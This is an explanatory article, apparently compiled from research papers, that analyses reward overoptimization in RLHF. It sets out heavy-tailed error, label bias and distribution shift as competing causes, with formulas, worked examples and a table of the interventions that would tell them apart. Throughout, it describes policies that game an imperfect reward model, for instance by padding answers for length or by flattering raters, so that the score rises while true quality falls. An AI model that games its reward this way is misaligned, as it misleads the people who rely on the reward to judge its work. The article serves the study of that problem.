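# Experiments that separate heavy-tailed error, bias and distribution shift as causes of reward overoptimization

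## What is reward overoptimization, and which three explanations compete?

Developers often train a language model to earn a high score from an imperfect judge of quality. In reward overoptimization, the model's outputs improve with the score at first, then get worse while the score keeps rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

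*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes reward overoptimization from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score doesn't quite measure what it was meant to. Lambert leaves open which errors in the training process cause this, and there are three competing explanations. The reward model might occasionally make enormous errors (heavy-tailed error), it might consistently overrate certain features, such as length (bias), or training might move the language model towards kinds of output on which nobody has checked the reward model (distribution shift).

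### How human preferences become a reward

The score usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns those preferences into a score that a computer can maximize. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the process in three steps.

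First, hired labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate them. The result is the base policy. (*Policy* is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever picks the actions; here the actions are pieces of text.)

Next come the preferences. Labellers see several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine in the case of InstructGPT, and rank them, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A second network, the reward model, takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training minimizes the average of

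$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. A gap of 2 between two rewards thus amounts to a prediction that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Only gaps matter: add 5 to every reward and the predictions stay the same. The labels are noisy, too. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

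In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for InstructGPT) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that people actually want. InstructGPT's developers also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the base policy, specifically to reduce overoptimization. With $\pi$ for the policy in training, $\pi_0$ for the base policy and $U$ for the proxy reward, the aim is to make

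$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

as large as possible, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, a policy that gives only the top thousandth of the base policy's answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged, has a KL divergence of $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ nats from the base policy. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty in 2026.

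There is also a way to optimize without training anything. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Let $u$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the base policy's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single draw $u$ is uniform; for the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$. So

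$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives 1.4 nats for $n=10$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. It assumes that no two draws are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most return the good one every time, which is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats from the base policy, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close when the draws rarely include the same text twice.

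### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true reward, but human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This model also replaced the human labellers. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, with no noise. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The smaller models' scores served as proxy rewards. Researchers can then track the gold reward while optimizing against a proxy, without collecting more human judgements.

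The gold reward rose and then fell, under best-of-n and reinforcement learning alike. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and with the base policy's average gold reward set to zero, two curves fitted the averages:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods; $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once a curve falls below zero, the optimized policy is worse than the initial policy. The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for very small $d$, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the best-of-n curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$ before running $n=60{,}000$,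 so its fit at 10 nats was a prediction.

Results for individual prompts vary widely around the averages. One prompt was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy model of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold reward was higher than the sponge answer's. So the gold reward is also an imperfect measure of answer quality. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the setup captures the mismatch between proxy and gold reward but not the mismatch between labels and what people intend.

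Any explanation must also account for several of their other results. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the fall in gold reward. Increasing the policy's size hardly changed the fall, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. A KL penalty did no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

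*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys reports of the same pattern in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small case in which a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% over thirty training steps while its proxy reward rose.

### Three explanations of the fall

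All the explanations concern the reward model's error. Put the proxy reward $U$ and the true reward $V$ on the same scale and write

$$U=V+X,$$

where $X$ is the error. Overoptimization is then a stretch of optimization over which the average of $U$ rises while the average of $V$ falls, which is the working definition that Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adopts. Error alone is not enough to cause it. If a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, Wahi points out, it still ranks the answers perfectly and optimization does no damage. What matters is how $X$ varies from one answer to the next.

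The heavy-tail explanation concerns only how large the errors can get. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)\to\infty$ as $x\to\infty$ for every $t>0$. The normal distribution is light-tailed. The chance of exceeding its mean by 5 standard deviations is about 3 in ten million, and the chance of exceeding it by 10 is less than 1 in $10^{23}$. A Pareto distribution with $\Pr(X>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\ge 1$ is heavy-tailed, and doubling $x$ always divides the chance of exceeding it by 8.

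In its strongest form, this explanation holds that heavy-tailed error is enough to cause overoptimization by itself. The reward model may be right on average and have no systematic leanings, but it gives extremely high scores to a few unremarkable answers that the base policy could produce. The highest-scoring answers are mostly good under mild optimization, but under heavy optimization they are mostly these overscored ones, and the average true reward falls back towards the base policy's level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether over-optimization is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

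Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty offers little protection here. With the Pareto error above, errors over 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a hundred adds more than 10 to the average proxy reward but only about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. With a normal error of variance 1, a gain of 10 would require 50 nats.

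The bias explanation is that the reward model systematically scores some feature higher or lower than it deserves. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is an answer's true acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward. Length is the standard example. Wang and colleagues trace length bias to the human raters, who find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Bias towards flattery arises similarly, because raters tend to favour answers that affirm their views.

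In the strongest version of this account, the reward model's scores are biased from the outset, even for ordinary answers, and optimization amplifies the bias because padding an answer is easier than improving it. This can happen however light the tail of the error is. Using several reward models helps little if they all learned from the same sort of labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduced the problem without eliminating it, because all of them made similar errors.

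The distribution-shift explanation concerns where the reward model's errors are. The reward model learned from answers that the base policy wrote, but the policy's answers change as optimization proceeds. Distribution shift is the difference between these two sets of answers. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that more labels on the base policy's answers cannot solve this problem. Even with unlimited labels, training would find the parameters that best fit human preferences on those answers, not on the answers the policy writes now. In general, the same parameters are best for both only at the first update. This argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. With unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to be right everywhere would fit both sets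 of answers.

These accounts overlap, which is a large part of why they are hard to separate. For example, a reward model might give slightly too much credit for each extra paragraph in ordinary answers and far too much in fifty-paragraph answers. This model is biased towards length, and its error grows as the policy moves beyond the lengths in the training data. If the error grows fast enough, the base policy's rare fifty-paragraph answers also give it a heavy tail. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate distribution shift. In their example, longer answers are better within the training data, but the proxy model extrapolates this pattern to lengths where it no longer holds. On the bias account, by contrast, the reward model already overrates length on the base policy's own answers. Wahi points out more generally that a proxy can be badly wrong close to the base policy, in which case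 optimization does harm by concentrating probability locally, without moving far from that policy.

### The puzzle

Ordinary noise cannot produce the rise and fall. Call the error independent if its distribution, over outputs of the base policy, is the same at every level of true reward. Gao and colleagues showed that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and both normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+\big(u-\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

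When true reward and noise have equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward, and the other half is noise. True reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Since their gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise has a different shape or something besides noise contributes. They expected that the reward model's failure outside its training distribution explains most of the fall, and hence the constant $b$, but they did not run an experiment to test this.

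The identity would also not cover heavy-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues tested for it in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They judged the scores to be consistent with light tails. They had also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without bound. Overoptimization should not happen under those assumptions. Because it does happen, they proposed dropping the independence assumption and suggested that the features that make the error large may also make the answer bad.

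Dependence can do this even when it looks harmless. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward $V$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. The tails are light, and the error has mean 0 at every value of $V$. Among answers whose proxy reward exceeds 1, the average true reward is about 0.74. Among those whose proxy reward exceeds 4, it is only about 0.32, because almost all of them have a middling true reward and a large positive error. (Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It in fact tends to 1, the top of the noisy band, but it does drop first.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, and a lighter tail on the error makes the goal collapse faster.

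But saying that error and true reward are dependent doesn't identify the cause, since bias and distribution shift would each make them dependent. Kwa and colleagues also left open two ways that heavy-tailed error could still be the cause. A better search might find extreme scores that theirs missed, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not.

### Why the cause matters

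Developers' one general-purpose response is a stronger KL penalty, which holds back good changes along with bad. More specific repairs depend on the cause. If rare, enormous errors cause the overoptimization, a bounded reward should prevent it, although Kwa and colleagues caution that clipping can misstate the goal where very large rewards are genuine. If the errors differ at random from one reward model to the next, averaging the models' rewards should cancel them out. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that optimizing against the average of more and more reward models approaches the result of optimizing the gold reward, provided the errors are unbiased, because averaging does not remove errors that the models share.

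If the cause is a shared bias, the remedy is to find the feature responsible and correct for it, but the correction can create a new problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a training run in which penalizing length shifted the optimization pressure to expressed confidence, and factual accuracy dropped. If the cause is distribution shift, the remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers, which Ackermann and colleagues describe as costly and slow, or to reweight the old labels to resemble new ones.

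A fix aimed at the wrong cause wastes effort. New labels on the policy's latest answers will not stop it from padding them if the labelers still mistake length for thoroughness. Capping the reward will not stop the padding either if the reward model gives each padded answer a modest bonus that stays well under the cap.

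## What does each explanation predict that the others do not?

To test the explanations against one another, researchers can either compare the shape of the gold-reward curve with what each predicts, or change something about the reward and see whether gold reward still falls. The shape is easier to measure and rules out some kinds of error. But it cannot separate bias from distribution shift, because a single error can count as both and still produce the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted.

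The predictions depend a little on how the optimization works. Besides best-of-n, the theory uses two idealized methods. Thresholding keeps the base policy's answers that score at least $t$ and discards the rest. Exponential reweighting gives the policy

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda U(y)},\qquad \lambda=1/\beta,$$

which is the exact maximizer of the KL-penalized objective. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes RLHF in these terms, though real training only approximates it. Under all three methods, the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ depends only on the answer's proxy reward and never decreases as that reward rises. Call this ratio the weight, $w(U)$. For best-of-n it is $nF(U)^{n-1}$, where $F(U)$ is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score lower.

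### Independent error with a light tail

If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normal, the average true reward is a linear function of the proxy reward, by Gao and colleagues' identity. The methods above choose answers by proxy reward alone, so the average true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in proxy reward, and more optimization never lowers it. If both variances are 1, choosing the best of 1,000 answers raises the proxy reward by about 4.6 and the true reward by about 2.3 on average. If the error's variance is 9 instead, the proxy reward rises by about 10.3 and the true reward by only about 1.0.

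Gao and colleagues use this to interpret their fitted constants. Their proxy rewards rise roughly in proportion to $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so they attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and $a$ to noise.

The result does not depend much on the normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that thresholding raises the average true reward without limit if the error $X$ is independent of the true reward $V$, $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ tends to zero as $t$ grows, and $V$ has a finite mean and no upper bound. Their proof compares good answers with slightly worse ones. To pass a threshold of 10, an answer with $V=0$ needs an error above 10, while an answer with $V=1$ needs an error above 9. If the error is standard normal, the better answer is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. This advantage grows with the threshold, so for any level $c$, almost all the answers that pass a high enough threshold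 have a true reward above $c$.

Exponential reweighting has an even simpler property. Because $e^{\lambda(V+X)}=e^{\lambda V}e^{\lambda X}$, reweighting two independent quantities by their sum is the same as reweighting each separately. The average true reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda V}]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over the base policy's answers. The error has dropped out. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is the variance of $V$ under the new policy, which cannot be negative, so weakening the KL penalty never lowers the true reward. This is a quick route to Kwa and colleagues' result that a weaker penalty brings unlimited true reward when the tails are light. It requires only that $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda V}]$ and $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda X}]$ are finite.

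An exponential tail is the borderline case for thresholding. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a true reward $V$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error $X$ with $\Pr(X>x)=e^{-x/s}$. Once the threshold exceeds 1, an answer's chance of passing is proportional to $e^{V/s}$. Raising the threshold further lowers every answer's chance by the same factor, so the average true reward of the answers that pass levels off, at about 0.90 for $s=0.1$ and 0.58 for $s=1$, compared with 0.5 for the base policy. A gold curve can therefore rise and then go flat without a heavy tail or a bias.

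### Independent error with a heavy tail

With the Pareto error $\Pr(X>x)=x^{-3}$, by contrast, true reward matters less as the selection threshold rises. At a threshold of 10, an answer with $V=1$ is only 1.37 times as likely to pass as one with $V=0$. At a threshold of 100, the ratio is 1.03.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward under thresholding then returns to the base policy's level. Their conditions are that the error is independent and subexponential and that the true reward has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: it means that the sum of two errors is extreme almost only when one of them is extreme by itself. The proof divides the answers that pass a high threshold $t$ by their true reward:

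- Answers with very low $V$ are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to pass.
- Among answers with ordinary $V$, the chance of passing is nearly constant, so selection leaves their mix as it was.
- Answers that combine a fairly high $V$ with a fairly high error are rare, since they need two unusual things at once.
- Answers with $V$ close to $t$ are much rarer than errors close to $t$, because the true reward has the lighter tail.

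When the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, nearly all the answers that pass a high proxy-reward threshold are ordinary answers with an enormous error, and their average true reward is the same as the base policy's. If the true reward has the much heavier tail, thresholding selects answers with high true reward.

These are statements about the limit, but the rise and fall is easy to see in a small example. Let $V$ be standard normal, and let a glitch add 100 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. The best of 100 answers usually avoids the glitch and has an average true reward of about 2.3. The best of 3,000 usually doesn't, and the average drops to 0.9. (By $n=100{,}000$ it is back at 2.5, because about a hundred glitched answers now compete with one another and the best of them wins. With a genuine heavy tail there is always a larger error further out,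 so the return to the base level is permanent.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot the same rise and return for a power-law error. To avoid the fall when the true reward is bounded, they advise keeping at least a fraction of answers equal to the error's standard deviation divided by the true reward's. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and true reward, this would be the top 14%. The rule is not general, because in their example with a power-law true reward the fall started only at around the top one in four million. For a log-normal error, their computations gave a rise, a fall and a second rise, a result they treat with caution. The second rise cannot last, because a log-normal error with a bounded true reward meets Kwa and colleagues' conditions.

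The KL penalty brings in a separate argument, which needs no independence. Take any heavy-tailed proxy reward, pick a high value $t$, and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average proxy reward, because a fraction $c/t$ of the answers now score more than $t$. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence tends to zero as $t$ grows. For a normal tail, the logarithm grows like $t^2$, so the KL divergence is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models by reweighting complete texts according to their reward, then working out the next-word probabilities that would produce those texts. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change its average, so such a policy has a huge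 proxy reward but almost no improvement in true reward.

But this proves only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues say that other outcomes are more likely under an ordinary KL penalty. The exponential formula is another reason for doubt. A real reward model's scores are finite, so an exact optimum exists, and if the error is independent, the true reward at that optimum never falls as the penalty weakens. Heavy-tailed independent error predicts that true reward rises and then falls back under best-of-n and thresholding, but for reinforcement learning the prediction depends on which policies the algorithm reaches.

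Penalties other than KL would behave differently. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_0[(\pi/\pi_0-1)^2]$, charges much more for making a rare answer common. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mathbb{E}_0[X]\le \sqrt{\chi^2}\;\mathrm{sd}_0(X),$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_0(X)$ is the error's standard deviation under the base policy. Making the Pareto example's one-in-a-billion errors happen once in a hundred answers, which costs so little KL, costs about 100,000 units of chi-squared. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online essay that grew into Kwa and colleagues' paper, credits Cassidy Laidlaw with a 2025 proof of a bound of this type. It adds that the penalty is restrictive, since it also stops the policy from making rare good answers common. If switching from KL to chi-squared at the same proxy gain removed the fall, that would count in favour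 of heavy tails.

The spread of the winning proxy scores is another clue, and measuring it requires no gold reward. If proxy rewards are normal with variance 1, the best score among 1,000 answers has a standard deviation of only about 0.35 across batches. If they have the Pareto tail, both the typical winning score and its spread grow in proportion to $n^{1/3}$.

### Independent error cannot make the policy worse than the base policy

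Heavy-tailed independent error can waste all the optimization, but it cannot do more damage than that. The proof takes a few lines. An answer with true reward $v$ receives an average weight of

$$g(v)=\mathbb{E}[w(v+X)].$$

The error has the same distribution at every $v$, and $w$ never decreases, so $g$ never decreases either. The weights average 1 over the base policy's answers. The change in true reward is therefore

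$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-\mathbb{E}_0[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(V,g(V)\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[(V-V')(g(V)-g(V'))\big]\ge 0,$$

where $V'$ is an independent copy of $V$. The two brackets never have opposite signs, so the product is never negative. Nothing here depends on the error's tail, as long as the averages exist. The scale of the proxy doesn't matter either, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. The argument still holds if some increasing transformation of the proxy equals an increasing function of the true reward plus independent error.

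In the discussion below *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a co-author makes the same point. A reader objected that being no better off than at the start is hardly a catastrophe. The co-author replied that independence rules out anything worse, and that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely but does not become worse than an untrained one.

A gold reward that falls below the base policy's level is therefore strong evidence against independent error. Best-of-n is a better method for this test than reinforcement learning. If the gold reward falls below that level under best-of-n, with enough prompts to exclude chance, the only remaining explanation is that error and true reward are dependent. Reinforcement learning can also cause the drop by damaging the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. The proof no longer applies there because two answers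 with the same proxy reward can gain different amounts of probability.

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve for gold reward returns to the base level at twice the peak's distance, and so at 4 times its KL divergence. Their data extend to 10 nats, so the gold reward could have crossed the base level within the measured range only if it peaked before 2.5 nats, or roughly $n=32$. Gao and colleagues say that $b$ implies an unbounded loss in the limit, which independent error could never cause, but this extrapolates the formula. A decline from the peak that stops above the base level would be compatible with a heavy tail.

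### What dependence adds

Many readers of the essay thought independence was the wrong assumption. One gave the example of smiles, which ordinarily indicate happiness but would not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. The relation between proxy and goal changes from one domain to another, and independent noise cannot represent that change.

Dependence alone is not enough to produce a peak, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse the case in which $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with any covariance. The average true reward at each proxy reward is again a straight line, now with slope

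$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}.$$

If the true reward varies more than the error, the slope is positive and optimization always raises true reward. If the error varies more and has a sufficiently negative covariance with the true reward, the slope is negative and optimization lowers true reward from the first step. For example, if the true reward has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each additional point of proxy reward lowers true reward by a quarter of a point. Neither case produces a peak in true reward, which requires the relation between error and true reward to change as the proxy reward increases.

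Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, in this model, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring answers tends to zero even while the true reward keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A vanishing correlation among the top-scoring answers is therefore a poor test for overoptimization.

Their proof covers only jointly normal variables, but their abstract concludes more broadly that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Kwa and colleagues' example, in which only middling answers receive noise, shows that this is false. If every answer received noise from the same distribution, the average true reward of those scoring above 4 would be about 0.98 instead of 0.32, and it would keep rising with the threshold. So making the reward model perfectly accurate on the best and worst answers made optimization against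 it less effective. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* draws the worrying lesson that, with light-tailed independent error, optimization succeeds partly because excellent answers are overrated as often as mediocre ones.

In that example the true reward stays above the base level, but it can fall much lower when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the true reward. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the true reward is never negative and averages 1, and large errors go with low true reward. For one choice of parameters, the error $X$ satisfies $\Pr(X>x)=x^{-2}$ for $x\ge1$, and the average true reward of answers whose error exceeds $x$ is also $x^{-2}$. Answers with an error above 10 therefore have an average true reward of 0.01. Under strong optimization the true reward goes to zero, its lowest possible value.

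El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a slightly heavier tail where the true reward is lower. Optimization then drives the average true reward to minus infinity. A developer who checked the reward model's average error separately on good, mediocre and bad answers would find nothing wrong.

Dependence can also have a more ordinary source, a limited budget. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a model in which people value several features, the proxy includes only some of them, and improving any feature uses up part of the budget. Optimization takes resources from the features that the proxy omits. For example, when an answer's length is limited, using more words to sound thorough leaves fewer for being correct. Gao and colleagues note that this model produces curves very similar to theirs in toy settings.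 This is a reason for caution when inferring a cause from the shape of a curve.

### One curve, two causes

A worked example makes the problem precise. Let $L$ be a feature of the answer, such as its length, measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and let it be standard normal under the base policy. Extra length helps at first and then hurts, but the reward model gives every unit of length the same credit:

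$$V=kL-\tfrac{b}{2}L^2,\qquad U=kL,\qquad X=\tfrac{b}{2}L^2,$$

with $k$ and $b$ positive. Exponential reweighting multiplies the normal density of $L$ by $e^{\lambda kL}$, which moves its mean from 0 to $\mu=\lambda k$ and leaves the variance at 1. The KL divergence between two such normal distributions is $\mu^2/2$, so $\mu=\sqrt2\,d$. The average of $L^2$ is $\mu^2+1$ after optimization and 1 before. The gains over the base policy are therefore

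$$\Delta U=k\mu=\sqrt2\,k\,d,\qquad \Delta V=k\mu-\tfrac{b}{2}\mu^2=\sqrt2\,k\,d-b\,d^2.$$

The second formula is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, $d(a-bd)$, with $a=\sqrt2\,k$. The first formula matches their observation that proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

With $k=1$ and $b=\tfrac12$, the true reward peaks 1 point above the base level at a KL divergence of 2 nats, where the average length is 2 standard deviations above normal. It is back at the base level at 8 nats and 3 points below it at 18 nats, where the proxy reward has risen by 6. Best-of-n also gives a rise and fall, since the longest of 1,000 answers averages 3.24 standard deviations above normal, close to the 3.44 that exponential reweighting gives at the same KL divergence. The example does not reproduce the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning curve. Unlike exact reweighting, real training makes some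 changes that add KL divergence but are not rewarded.

The proxy reward here is normal, and the error is a multiple of a squared normal variable, whose tail falls off exponentially, so both are light-tailed. Measurements of this reward model's tails would show that they are light, as Kwa and colleagues found for the open models, but overoptimization would still occur. A good fit to Gao and colleagues' formula is therefore not evidence for any particular cause.

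The error can be described as both a bias and a result of distribution shift. It is a bias because the reward model over-rewards extra length in any answer longer than average, including those from the base policy. But $kL$ is also the best straight-line fit to the true reward on the base policy's answers, and the fit becomes bad only because the policy shifts to lengths that were rare in the training data.

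The difference appears only when someone intervenes, for example by collecting new labels. Two developers could have this same reward model and gold curve for different reasons. The first has accurate labels but a model that can only fit straight lines. If she collects new labels when the average length is $\mu$ and refits by least squares, the new slope is $k-b\mu$. This slope reaches zero at the peak of the gold curve, where the model stops rewarding longer answers, so the gold score never falls. The second developer has labellers who think that longer is always better. New labels give her the same slope $k$ as before, and the policy goes past the peak. To prevent this, she has to correct the labels or subtract the undeserved credit for length.

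Each cause can usefully be defined by the intervention that removes the fall in true reward. Distribution shift is the cause if the fall goes away when the reward model is trained on fresh labels of the current policy's answers, from the same labelling process. Bias is the cause if the fall remains after that training but goes away after correcting how much a feature adds to the reward. Heavy-tailed error is the cause if the fall goes away after removing only the rare extreme scores. The fall in a single run can have more than one cause, and then each matching intervention should remove only part of it.

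Gao and colleagues took their labels directly from the gold reward, so biased labellers cannot explain the fall in gold reward they found, although the proxy models could still have learned biases of their own. In the straight-line example, more labels on the base policy's answers would make no difference, because the line already has the best slope. Gao and colleagues found that more labels reduced the fall, so a model too simple to fit the truth is not the whole explanation, and errors from limited data must have contributed.

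### What the interventions should do

Some of the interventions separate the causes less well than they appear to. Capping the reward, the obvious test for a heavy tail, prevents overoptimization from any cause if the cap is low enough, because it ends the optimization early. In the length example, capping the proxy at the score of an answer 2 standard deviations longer than normal keeps the gain at about 1.2 points, no matter how strong the optimization is. With the cap at 5 standard deviations, the policy ends up 1.3 points below the base level.

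A high cap has the opposite problem. In the glitch example, a cap of 5 leaves the glitched answers ahead of almost all the others, so strong optimization still selects them. A cap of 2 lets ordinary good answers tie with them, and the average true reward stays near 2.3. Squashing the reward with a smooth increasing function such as a sigmoid cannot affect best-of-n, because the ranking stays the same. The most informative version uses reinforcement learning with an unchanged KL penalty and a cap just above the scores of ordinary good answers. This removes the huge reward for extreme errors and barely changes the reward for moderate ones.

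Averaging reward models is similarly weak against heavy tails. If $m$ models have independent Pareto errors, averaging them divides the probability of a given extreme error by only about $m^2$. In the glitch example, averaging five models puts a 20-point bonus on about five times as many answers. Taking the median or the lowest score works much better, because several models would have to overrate the same answer.

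Repeated retraining comes with a numerical prediction. Gao and colleagues suppose that developers split a reinforcement-learning run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If distances add up across stages and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is

$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

Retraining recovers $b\,d\log k$ of the loss but does not reduce the noise reflected in $a$. The formula is expected to fail when the stages become very short. It also assumes that the new labels are correct, so a smaller recovery than predicted could mean that the labels are biased.

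Adding artificial error to a reward can show that a heavy tail is sufficient to cause overoptimization, and whether real training behaves like the idealized methods. It cannot show that natural reward models have heavy-tailed error, because adding independent heavy-tailed error should damage best-of-n whatever caused the original overoptimization. The table gives the predictions for each cause acting alone.

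| Measurement or intervention | Heavy-tailed independent error | Bias in the labels | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward under very strong best-of-n | Returns to the base level, never below it | Can fall below the base level | Can fall below the base level |
| Tail of the error on the base policy's answers | Heavy | Can be light | Can be light |
| Cap just above ordinary good scores, same KL penalty | Large improvement | Little change while the exploited answers score below the cap | Little change while the exploited answers score below the cap |
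| Median or lowest score of independently trained reward models | Removes most of the fall if extreme errors differ between models | Fall remains | Helps only where the models extrapolate differently |
| New labels on the policy's own answers, same labelling process | Corrects the errors found so far, but others remain | Fall remains | Removes the fall |
| Correcting the credit for a known feature | No effect | Removes the fall if it is the right feature | Removes the fall if the model extrapolates wrongly on that feature |

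## What happens when error with a known tail is added to the reward?

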